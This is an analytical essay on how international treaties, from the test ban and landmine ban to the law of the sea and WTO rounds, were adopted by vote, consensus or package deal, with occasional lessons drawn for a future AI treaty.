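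A state's vote on the Arms Trade Treaty was a poor guide to whether it joined. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia and India also abstained and have not joined, nor have the three states that voted no. Many of the treaty's more than 110 parties do not file the annual reports it requires. Britain and France kept selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during its air war in Yemen, despite evidence that its strikes were killing civilians.

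### How 44 names restored the veto

The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any fifty states, and it entered into force in December 2014. The test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 particular states. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, explains that these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a clause that would include India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to continue. India could not block the treaty's adoption in the General Assembly, but the clause let it block entry into force. In the Assembly debate, India objected to having its ratification required, arguing that treaties should rest on voluntary agreement (United Nations, 1996).

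Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that 187 states have signed the test ban treaty and 178 have ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can enter into force. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the missing nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. If the treaty had required any sixty ratifications, as the Rome Statute did, it would have been in force by about 2001. Its members could then have demanded on-site inspections. They still cannot do so, though a provisional network of sensors already detects explosions worldwide.

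The record on testing itself is more encouraging. No state that signed the treaty has openly carried out a nuclear explosion in the three decades since, even though the treaty is not in force. The United States has, however, accused Russia and China of very small explosions. The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit for this restraint, because the five oldest nuclear powers had all finished their main test programmes by the time they signed, and the richest of them could replace some tests with computer simulations. Three states that had not signed did test. India, which lost the vote, tested in 1998, within two years of it, and Pakistan followed within weeks. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

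### A landmine ban without the largest armies

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated it outside the UN convention on inhumane weapons, which works by consensus. In May 1996 the parties to that convention had agreed only to restrict such mines. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Delegates in Oslo finished the text in under three weeks in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in December. The treaty entered into force in March 1999.

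The Oslo conference adopted the landmine ban without holding a vote, although *The Consensus Syndrome*, Løvold's opinion piece in favour of majority decisions, lists it among the treaties that states adopted by vote. The conference's rules did allow a two-thirds vote, and this affected the bargaining. The United States arrived with a list of demands, including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay for some duties. Under consensus it could have blocked the treaty until it got them, but in Oslo it could see that it did not have the votes. It withdrew its proposals the day before the conference ended and stayed out of the treaty.

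The resulting treaty bans parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring the mines, allows no reservations, and requires parties to destroy their stocks within four years. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of countries producing them has fallen from over fifty to about a dozen. The treaty may also have affected some states that never joined. The United States, for example, has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. The treaty cannot have caused the US export ban, which dates from 1992, five years before the treaty. The United States then exported no anti-personnel mines for three decades, until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, another non-member, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

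Russia's war led to the treaty's first withdrawals. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia and said that they needed the option of using mines to deter an attack. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although its text does not allow this. About 160 parties remain, but most of them have little use for mines at present. The five that left were among the few for which the ban had become a serious burden, as Downs and colleagues would predict. For nearly three decades, Russia's absence had not stopped other countries from keeping their promises. Members of an AI treaty could likewise comply for years despite a non-member's absence, then withdraw if its systems began to look like a military threat.

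### A court that can try the citizens of non-members

The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. The final conference lasted five weeks and followed more than two years of preparatory meetings. On its last day, India and the United States proposed amendments. Norway moved that the conference take no action on them and won both votes, with more than 110 states in favour and fewer than 20 against. The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. Delegations did not vote by name, so there is no official list of the seven, but China, Israel and the United States said they had voted against.

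The statute went further than the United States wanted. The prosecutor can open an investigation without the Security Council's permission, and the court can try a citizen of a non-member for crimes committed on a member's territory. The statute places no duties on the American government, but an American soldier could in principle stand trial under it. This is one reason a government might care about losing a vote on a treaty that does not bind it.

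The statute entered into force in 2002, and about 125 states have joined, but China, India, Russia and the United States have not. The United States has at times obstructed the court and at times used it selectively. Congress passed a law in 2002 that restricted cooperation with the court, and the government pressed about a hundred countries to promise not to hand over Americans to it. But the United States let the Security Council refer the war in Darfur to the court in 2005, and voted to refer Libya in 2011. It imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again from 2025.

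Members have an uneven record too. They must arrest anyone wanted by the court, but Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in 2024 and Hungary received Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025 without arresting them. Hungary gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2025, effective a year later, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave. The Philippines, however, handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, six years after leaving the court.

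### A nuclear ban without nuclear weapons

The treaty banning nuclear weapons was the fastest of these to negotiate and has produced the least visible change in behaviour. The General Assembly called for talks in December 2016. Delegates met for about four weeks in total and adopted the text in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against. In a statement reproduced by Disarmament Awareness Day, it said that the text conflicted with its NATO obligations, had inadequate verification provisions and undermined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

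The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is very ambitious, banning both possession of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. But its members comply almost by default, because none had nuclear weapons when they joined and nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. A treaty can therefore require little change from its members even when its text would demand a lot from states that haven't joined.

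Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of 45 Asian states as parties, signatories or other supporters. The region's five nuclear-armed states all oppose the treaty, as do Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. No nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the treaty. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, and some investors have cited it when selling shares in companies that make them.

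Even without the nuclear powers, the remaining states still disagreed on some issues. Their first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a political declaration and nine decisions, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off a trust fund to pay for it. They decided everything by consensus, as they had at their three earlier meetings, although their rules allow a two-thirds vote.

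### Votes that bind existing members

Few treaties let a majority of parties tighten the terms for a minority that objects once the treaty is in force. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 691 environmental agreements and found 491 procedures for amending them. Most of these procedures let any party veto the adoption of an amendment, and the rest usually let outvoted states opt out of it. Agreements whose members are very unequal in power are less likely to have an amendment procedure, and the procedures they do have tend to protect each state's consent more strongly. Bélanger and Morin infer that dominant states do not want to give up bargaining power in exchange for rules that others could change without them.

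Opt-outs let a treaty keep changing when some parties object, but they can leave parties bound by different rules. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans or restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, and its parties have added many to the original twelve. Of 20 additions that Bélanger and Morin counted, India had accepted eight, China eleven and Australia none.

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission can change its catch limits by a three-quarters vote. In July 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set the limits for all commercial whaling at zero, and gave the industry about three years to wind down. Recruitment partly explains the majority. Any state can join the commission, even a landlocked one, and membership had roughly doubled in the four years before the vote, with most of the new members opposed to whaling. Japan later encouraged sympathetic states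 to join as well, and in 2006 its side won a symbolic resolution by 33 votes to 32. A treaty that gives every state an equal vote and lets any state join encourages both sides to recruit members in this way.

A member that objects within a set period is not bound by a new limit. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium, and what they did next varied:

- Peru withdrew its objection within a year.
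- The Soviet Union kept its objection but stopped commercial whaling in 1987, and Russia has not resumed it.
- Norway kept its objection and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993.
- Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to cut its access to American fishing grounds. It then killed thousands of whales under an exemption for scientific research.

Iceland voted against the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling but did not file a formal objection. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to hunt whales.

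In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. Japan tried to persuade the International Whaling Commission to allow some commercial whaling, lost the vote in 2018 and left in 2019. It now hunts whales commercially in its own waters. Its departure hurt the commission but probably did less harm to whales, because Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and kills fewer whales than it did as a member.

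The moratorium seems to have reduced whaling by a fairly large amount. Commercial whalers caught more than 10,000 whales a year at the start of the 1980s, and in most years since the ban the total catch has been below 2,000, even including Japan's scientific whaling. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because several species were already scarce and demand for whale products was shrinking. American pressure also contributed where the vote alone could not. Japan withdrew its objection because the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but that threat stopped working once the United States had reserved those grounds for its own fleet.

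### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol allows no such opt-out when its parties tighten existing controls. They can adopt these changes, called adjustments, by a double majority, but have always done so by consensus. In 2007, for example, they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced CFCs in many products, by about ten years. A government that could lose a vote does better to bargain over the schedule or the funding, much as ministers do in Häge's account of the EU Council.

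The fund for developing countries and the availability of substitutes also made these decisions easier, so the possibility of a vote cannot be the whole explanation. But adding a new group of chemicals still requires an ordinary amendment, which allows a comparison of the two procedures within the same protocol. In 2009, some parties proposed adding HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. India, China and several Gulf states resisted for years, and the parties did not adopt the amendment until 2016. It entered into force in 2019. Cost and climate politics explain some of the delay, but opponents also had no reason to fear that a vote would bind them under this procedure.

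The Montreal Protocol also offers a rare example of parties overruling a major state. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The parties recorded Russia's objection but still adopted a decision that attached conditions to foreign help, including limits on Russian exports. Russia stayed in the treaty, donors then paid to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. The threat of trade limits and the offer of money together seem to have secured compliance that a majority vote alone might not have.

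Compliance since then has been high, and independent measurements of the atmosphere support the figures governments report. The most serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists found from these measurements that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

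### Shipping: a majority that did not hold

The most recent attempt to bind a powerful minority by vote has so far failed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, spent years on its Net-Zero Framework to cut ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The framework would set a fuel standard that becomes stricter each year and charge ships that miss it.

An IMO committee first approves the draft of such a rule by a simple majority of the member states voting. Only the 108 parties to the relevant treaty annex can then vote to adopt it, which takes a two-thirds majority of those voting. Governments do not have to ratify the amendment after adoption. It counts as accepted after ten months unless a third of the parties object, or the objectors hold at least half of the world's shipping tonnage. Six months later it binds every party except those that formally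 objected. This procedure, called tacit acceptance, avoids the long delay that the children's rights amendment faced.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia, which opposed the framework, called for a vote on it and lost by 63 to 16, according to UCL's *IMO MEPC 83 readout* (2025). Supporters had 80 percent of the votes cast, more than the two thirds they would need in October, and UCL's researchers expected the framework to be adopted. But many states had abstained, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by the shipping association BIMCO, and the United States had not attended.

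The United States then campaigned against the plan. Before the October session it threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Opponents also proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, under which two thirds of the parties would have to notify the IMO that they agreed. BIMCO notes that this could have delayed the rules well past the dates written into them, or kept them from ever taking effect. The committee adjourned before voting on this proposal. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year just after Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* explains that a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one, so the committee voted to adjourn without voting on adoption.

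Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. This tally is unofficial, and LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) explains that the IMO will release no record of the discussions until the session formally ends. If the figures are right, 127 states took part, so at least 19 of them had no right to vote on the framework itself. Adopting the framework required two thirds of the parties, but a bare majority of a larger group was enough to keep them from voting on it.

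Supporters might well have lost a vote on the framework itself. If all 49 opponents of the delay had voted for the framework and the abstainers had abstained again, adoption would have needed 22 more votes from the 57 states that favored the delay. That was possible, since China, India and Panama had all backed the adjournment after supporting the framework in April, according to S&P Global, and Seas At Risk says that several states on that side did not oppose the framework itself. But some of them were probably looking for a way to avoid choosing between the majority and the United States. A roll-call vote shows each government's choice to whoever has threatened it, whereas under consensus a threatened government can stay silent.

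Even if the vote had succeeded, the outvoted states could still have blocked the amendment if countries whose fleets made up half the world's tonnage had objected. A few countries register a very large share of that tonnage, and Liberia, which has one of the largest fleets, was among the opponents. The tonnage test gives such countries a collective veto, so supporters had to win over a large number of governments, including enough of those with large fleets.

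During 2026 the IMO moved back towards consensus. *IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus (2026)* describes a spring session that ended with a commitment to rebuild agreement and a plan to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. A working group failed to agree on a text in November. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that, on the opening morning of the December meeting, the IMO reassigned the day reserved for the framework vote to its regular committee. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) relays a report that an American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

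The meeting produced a three-page outline instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes how it weakens the 2025 framework. The outline replaces two tiers of emissions targets with a single path, at least at first, and does not specify the new targets. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in clean-shipping projects that might earn them a return, an idea from a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules could be adopted in late 2027 and would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Carbon Brief sees no guarantee that even this version would win enough votes.

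Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work of writing guidelines and certifying fuels (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, since the rules depend on governments to inspect ships in their ports and enforce the limits on their own fleets. But most of the IMO's members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still favoured the stronger framework, and they are now negotiating from a weaker text.

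### The record by yardstick

The eight cases differ too much in subject for a ranking, and the entries on depth are judgments.

| Text or rule | Speed | Depth | Holdouts | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Vote 3 weeks after the block; not in force after 30 years | Total ban, though most testing had ended | Nine of 44 required states missing | No signatory has openly tested; India, Pakistan and North Korea have |
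| Arms Trade Treaty | Vote 5 days after the block; in force 21 months later | Moderate; exporters judge most risks | All three objectors still outside | Patchy reporting, disputed sales |
| Landmine ban | 11 months from invitation to text; in force 17 months later | High for states with a use for mines | China, India, Russia and the US outside | Mostly strong until five states left |
| Rome Statute | Five-week final conference; in force 4 years later | High; covers some citizens of non-members | Same four outside; US sanctions | Uneven on arrests |
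| Nuclear weapons ban | Under 7 months from mandate to text; in force 3½ years later | Low for members | Every nuclear-armed state outside | Near automatic |
| Whaling moratorium | About 3 years from vote to effect | High | Objections, then exits by Iceland and Japan | Large fall in catches |
| Ozone adjustments | Normally 6 months from notice to effect | High | No opt-out; funding and trade limits help | High, with one serious breach |
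| Shipping framework | Not adopted 20 months after approval | High in 2025, weaker in 2026 | US and Saudi-led group won a delay | None yet to measure |

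## Package deals in the law of the sea and world trade

Most of the votes described so far concerned a single subject, so a reluctant government could do little except ask for a weaker text or stay out. A package deal can offer that government a gain elsewhere in the same treaty. Negotiators used package deals to write the modern law of the sea and to create the World Trade Organization (WTO). They tried almost the same formula again in the Doha Round of trade talks and failed.

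### From four ocean treaties to one

The UN first tried separate ocean treaties. A 1958 conference produced four conventions, on the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf, and each state could choose which to join. Treves reports in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that most newly independent countries did not ratify them. Delegates failed to agree on how wide a territorial sea could be in 1958 and again in 1960, when a compromise fell one vote short of a two-thirds majority.

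In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 and decided that ocean issues were too closely connected to negotiate separately. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which had hundreds of proposals but no draft treaty, opened in December 1973 and began substantive work in Caracas the next year.

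The number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Pardo's speech, so developing countries could have outvoted the maritime powers. But delegates doubted that rules passed over the objections of major states would last. According to a United Nations (2014) history of the conference, they therefore added a "gentleman's agreement" to the rules of procedure, under which they would make every effort to reach consensus and not vote on substance until they had exhausted those efforts.

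The rules made it hard for a delegation to get a vote. The president could postpone a first vote for up to ten days, and had to if 15 delegations asked, which gave everyone time to look for a compromise. The conference then had to decide that it had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Both that decision and the adoption of the treaty required two thirds of the states voting, including a majority of all those taking part in the session. In the earlier example of 150 states with 60 abstaining, the majority requirement would raise the votes needed from 60 to 76.

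### How the chairs took over the drafting

Lake recounts in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* that on 18 April 1975, after six weeks of deadlock in Geneva, delegates asked the chairs of the three main committees to write a single text each. The chairs could choose among the proposals or write their own wording, and the delegates had the texts by 7 May.

Delegates found these texts hard to change. In 1977 the conference's senior officers, known as the Collegium, merged them into one draft and agreed to make only changes that had "widespread and substantial support". Before 1975, a state could keep a clause out by objecting to it, but once a clause was in the officers' draft, its opponents needed broad support to remove it.

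Small groups worked on the hardest questions, and some formed on their own initiative. Delegations left out of these groups were unhappy but tolerated the arrangement because the full conference had to consider the results.

In April 1982, delegations submitted 30 amendments. The president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, postponed voting on them for eight days and tried to broker agreement. The conference voted on only a few amendments and rejected them all. One was Turkey's proposal to remove the ban on reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exempt itself from part of it. A package deal needs such a ban because otherwise a state could keep the clauses it wanted and opt out of the concessions it had made for them.

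On 30 April, developing countries asked whether anyone objected to adopting the convention by consensus. Koh read out a letter from the United States requesting a roll-call vote, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. In the vote, 130 countries were in favour, 4 were against (Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela) and 17 abstained, including the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany.

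### The trades inside the convention

| States | What they gained | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal states | A 12-mile territorial sea and rights over resources out to 200 miles | Free navigation for others beyond 12 miles |
| Naval and shipping powers | Passage through international straits that coastal states cannot suspend | Wider coastal zones and the loss of distant fishing grounds |
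| Island nations such as Indonesia | Sovereignty over the waters between their islands | Sea lanes open to foreign ships |
| Landlocked states | Access to the sea and a claim to some surplus fish | Their neighbours' 200-mile zones |
| Developing countries | An international authority over deep-seabed minerals | Mining by foreign companies under its licences |

The package centred on a trade between coastal states and naval powers. A 12-mile limit would bring more than a hundred straits within territorial waters, where coastal states could have restricted warships and submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union cared more about guaranteed passage through these straits than about fish off other countries' coasts. Many coastal states had the opposite priorities. Each side could therefore give up something it valued less, as in the earlier example of issue linkage.

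### The part that kept the United States out

Industrialised countries were also supposed to accept the seabed-mining rules, known as Part XI, in return for the navigation rules. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, refused. Part XI capped production, required companies to sell their technology to a mining enterprise run by the new International Seabed Authority, and did not guarantee the United States a seat on the Authority's council. It also allowed three quarters of the parties to change the mining rules for everyone at a later review conference, if they then ratified the change. The United States would not accept this risk of being outvoted.

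The United States also found it could get much of the package without joining. In 1983 Reagan claimed a 200-mile zone for the United States and announced that the country would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea. Other states could do little to deny it those benefits, because many of the rules were becoming customary law. The United States was therefore able to pick and choose among the rules from outside, which the ban on reservations stopped members from doing.

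Most other industrialised countries stayed out too. When the convention received its 60th ratification, in November 1993, nearly all its parties were developing countries. It would enter into force a year later with few members that could finance the Authority or mine the seabed. Metal prices had fallen, commercial mining had not begun, and support for state-run enterprises had faded, so both sides had less reason to defend their old positions.

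After four years of informal talks under the UN Secretary-General, the General Assembly adopted a revision in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. It removed the production caps and the compulsory sale of technology, dropped the power to impose amendments by a three-quarters majority, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the council if it joined. It also divided the council into voting groups and let a majority in any group block a decision, so three of the four states in the group of large consumers of the minerals can do so. This gave the industrialised countries collective vetoes much like those in the ozone treaty.

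The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, almost 12 years after it opened for signature and 21 years after the conference began. It now has about 170 parties, and Treves credits the revision for this wide membership. The United States is still not a party. Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in 1994, but it has never received the two-thirds vote it needs there.

The seabed dispute has since become more serious. The Trump administration is using a 1980 US law to license mining in international waters. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, notes that the Authority has still not adopted rules for commercial extraction. An American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is the furthest along. US regulators certified its exploration application, and conservation groups sued over that decision in September, according to the Center for Biological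 Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Rewriting Part XI brought in most of the industrialised world but not the United States, whose objections had shaped the revision most.

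### The Uruguay Round and the cost of refusing

World trade rules also used to come in separate agreements. From 1948, countries cut tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which generally required members to extend any cut to all other members. The Tokyo Round of talks, which ended in 1979, added optional codes on subjects such as subsidies. Most developing countries didn't join the codes but could often benefit from them anyway.

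The next round opened in Uruguay in September 1986, and its founding declaration made the negotiations a "single undertaking". Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, gives several explanations. One is that it overcame a demand by Brazil, India and their allies to keep services out of the GATT talks. Another is that American negotiators took up the idea in 1990 to prevent a repeat of the free-riding after the Tokyo Round. By the end of the round, the single undertaking meant that a government had to accept the new organisation and all its main agreements together, without reservations.

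Developing countries took on rules for services, patents and copyright that many of them had resisted. In return, rich countries promised to phase out their quotas on textiles and clothing and to accept some limits on farm subsidies. Every member also got a stronger system for settling disputes. Under GATT, the losing country could block a ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless there is a consensus to reject it, which would have to include the winning country.

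These trades only partly explain why so many countries accepted the package. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) argues that the United States and the European Community used their power to close the round. They joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligations to any GATT member that did not also join the WTO. A country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Steinberg calls consensus in trade talks "organized hypocrisy" because the formal equality of members hides this pressure.

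Governments signed the package in April 1994, after seven and a half years of negotiation instead of the planned four, and it took effect on 1 January 1995. It went deeper than earlier trade deals, since many members had to rewrite domestic laws. It is hard to say how much of this came from bundling and how much from coercion. The two worked together, because separate agreements would have let a country keep its market access and refuse the patent rules. Wolfe judged that members had mostly honoured the agreements, although they carried them out very unevenly.

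### Why the same formula failed at Doha

Trade ministers launched the Doha Round in November 2001 and again called it a single undertaking. Wolfe counted 151 "veto points" in the WTO by 2008, one for each member. That July, ministers met in Geneva to settle the main terms on farm and industrial goods. The WTO's director-general, Pascal Lamy, said that they had come close to agreement on 18 of 20 topics. They then deadlocked over the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. The United States and India could not agree on how easily countries should be able to use it, and the meeting ended without a deal on any of the topics.

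Nobody could repeat the threat of 1994 in the Doha round. A government that refused the package kept all its existing WTO rights, including the right to bring disputes. The United States and Europe could hardly leave the WTO to form a new organization without India, Brazil and China, whose markets had become much more important. The United States and Europe could pursue bilateral deals instead, so they too had less to lose if the round failed.

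At the Nairobi conference in 2015, ministers no longer agreed even to reaffirm the Doha mandate. Most of the agreements that members did complete were ones they had taken out of the package, including one on simpler customs procedures in 2013 and one on harmful fishing subsidies in 2022. Any member could still block these separate agreements, and in 2014 India held up the customs agreement for several months to get better terms for its public food stockpiles.

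### Going ahead without everyone

Some members have since turned to *plurilateral* agreements, which are agreements among willing members only. Participants can write one without the other members' permission, but adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires a consensus of all members.

The most widely supported is an agreement on investment facilitation, which would make procedures for foreign investors simpler and more transparent. Sauvant and Aggarwal (2026), in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, report that it has 131 backers, 94 of them developing countries, and call it modest by design. It does not require governments to open their markets to investors or let investors sue them. Supporters had formally asked about a dozen times to add it to the WTO rulebook before the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, according to IISD's *The World Trade Organization Investment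 Facilitation Agreement*. South Africa and Turkey eventually dropped their objections, but India blocked it alone.

India argues that such agreements erode the WTO's founding principles. The German research institute IDOS, in *After Yaoundé* (2026), thinks India mainly wants to protect its veto. Both could be true. A country that cannot block narrow agreements loses a way to press its demands on other subjects, and India used that leverage in 2014.

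Supporters of an agreement on electronic commerce took another route. According to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), 66 WTO members with about 70 percent of world trade decided at Yaoundé to apply it under interim arrangements. It will take effect once 45 of them have accepted it, and will forbid them to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. A ban covering all WTO members, in place since 1998, lapsed at the same conference because members could not agree to renew it. The United States, Brazil and India are outside the new agreement.

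The objectors still dispute its legal status. At a WTO meeting in October, the United States complained that the director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives acceptances, and the EU disagreed (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)). By then the agreement had 67 participants. The consensus rule still keeps both agreements out of the WTO's rulebook, and therefore out of its dispute system, but it cannot stop participants from applying them to one another.

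India may be softening its resistance. In September it proposed principles for safeguards that could allow plurilateral agreements into the rulebook, but experts disagree about whether this was a real concession or a way to look more cooperative (Trade β Blog, *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals*, 2026). The safeguards do not exist yet, and members could tie them to a wider package of WTO reforms. In early December, Mehta was still criticising India's resistance in *India's WTO Paradox* (2026). The reform talks are meant to produce some result at the next ministerial conference, in 2028, and all members want to keep the consensus rule.

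### When bundling raised ambition

Bundling worked best when states had different priorities, as naval powers and coastal states did in the law of the sea talks. In the Doha Round, several large members wanted both better access to foreign markets and protection for their own sensitive sectors. When members make such similar demands, a package offers fewer good trades, and each sector that would lose from it may give a government another reason to veto it.

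The consequences of refusing mattered at least as much. Countries that rejected the Uruguay package stood to lose market access they already had, whereas those that rejected the Doha package kept it. The law of the sea falls in between. Naval powers had good reason to negotiate because coastal states were making more and more unilateral claims. But once the navigation rules existed, the United States could use them without accepting Part XI. A package is harder to refuse if it contains a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders, such as access to advanced chips in some AI proposals.

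Procedure helped too, though it was not enough by itself. At the law of the sea conference, the draft was hard to alter, and delegates could call a vote but wanted to avoid one. The Doha negotiators also worked from chairs' texts, but had no realistic prospect of a vote. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that the WTO's treaty allows votes when consensus fails, but that members rely on consensus in practice. Even at the law of the sea conference, the threat of a vote did not move the United States, which lost the final vote and stayed out of the treaty.

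Large packages also take a long time to negotiate, and the value of their contents can change before they are finished. The law of the sea talks were still under way when an American election brought in a government that rejected Part XI. Falling metal prices later made Part XI easier to rewrite, and renewed demand for minerals has since made staying outside the Authority more attractive.

### One large agreement or several small ones?

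Shortly before the Geneva collapse, Wolfe argued that the WTO could not succeed without bundling. Members rarely gain equally from any one subject, so they need many subjects to balance the result. A package also makes it harder for a government to judge the whole deal by the part it likes least. The four ocean treaties of 1958 and the Tokyo Round codes support this argument, because states could choose freely among them and many avoided the rules that would have burdened them.

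The main argument for separate agreements is that a dispute over one cannot block the others. If the law of the sea conference had put seabed mining in its own treaty, industrialised countries might have ratified the rest years earlier. But developing countries had wanted the seabed regime from the start, and might then have refused the navigation rules. Narrow agreements are also easier to add to. The convention's amendment procedures are extremely difficult to use, according to Treves, so governments have supplemented it with separate agreements, which not every party has to join. The latest of these, a treaty on protecting marine life on the high seas, entered into force in January 2026.

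The agreements WTO members have reached since Doha are mostly less demanding than the Uruguay package, as Wolfe's argument implies. But a narrow agreement can still be deep if enough of the important states want it. In 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and many other information technology products. They wrote the cuts into their own tariff commitments, so they did not need a WTO consensus. The agreement would take effect only when participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in the products, which happened within months. Outsiders got the lower tariffs without having to cut their own, but they accounted for too little of the trade for this to matter much. Like the list of 44 states in the test ban treaty, the threshold created vetoes, here for any state with more than a tenth of the trade.

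## What constitution-making conventions show

In most treaty talks, delegates follow their governments' instructions, and a government can reject a compromise that all the delegates like. A drafting convention usually gives its members more freedom. Some supporters of an AI treaty want to borrow this procedure from national constitution-making, where it has a mixed record.

### Philadelphia, 1787

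After independence, thirteen American states formed a loose union under the Articles of Confederation. Its Congress could ask the states for money but not tax them, and every state legislature had to approve any change to the Articles. In 1782 Rhode Island, the smallest state, blocked a 5 percent import duty meant to pay war debts. New York blocked a second version a few years later.

In February 1787 Congress called for a convention "for the sole and express purpose of revising" the Articles of Confederation. Twelve states sent delegates, all but Rhode Island. According to Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*, the delegates kept the voting rules of the Articles without argument, so each state had one vote whatever its population. Pennsylvania's delegates had wanted to deny the small states an equal vote, but Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making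 Process*, notes that they never formally proposed it.

Other rules made it easier for delegates to change their minds. Delegates could not publish or repeat anything said in the room without permission, and they refused to record how individuals voted. In a debate reproduced by the Quill Project, Rufus King argued that the public did not need such a record because the convention's acts would not bind anyone. George Mason feared that a record would discourage members from changing their opinions. Delegates could also reopen any decision, on the same day if everyone agreed and otherwise with a day's notice, according to Teaching American History's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*.

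The chance to reopen votes mattered when the delegates decided how to choose a president. Elster cites William Riker's finding that their preferences among three methods formed a cycle, with majorities preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The winner in such a cycle depends on the order of the votes, so a single final vote would have settled the matter more or less by accident. The delegates kept returning to the question until they reached a compromise, which gave small states more presidential electors than their populations warranted.

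The equal vote also helped the small states in the dispute over Congress. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally, and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied that force would unite the country if persuasion did not. On 16 July, the convention voted five states to four, with Massachusetts split, to give every state the same number of senators. Virginia and Pennsylvania, two of the largest states, voted against. New York had no vote because two of its three delegates had gone home in protest six days earlier.

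The delegates finished in under four months. They went far beyond their instructions and wrote a new constitution, with a national government that could tax people directly.

### Nine states instead of thirteen

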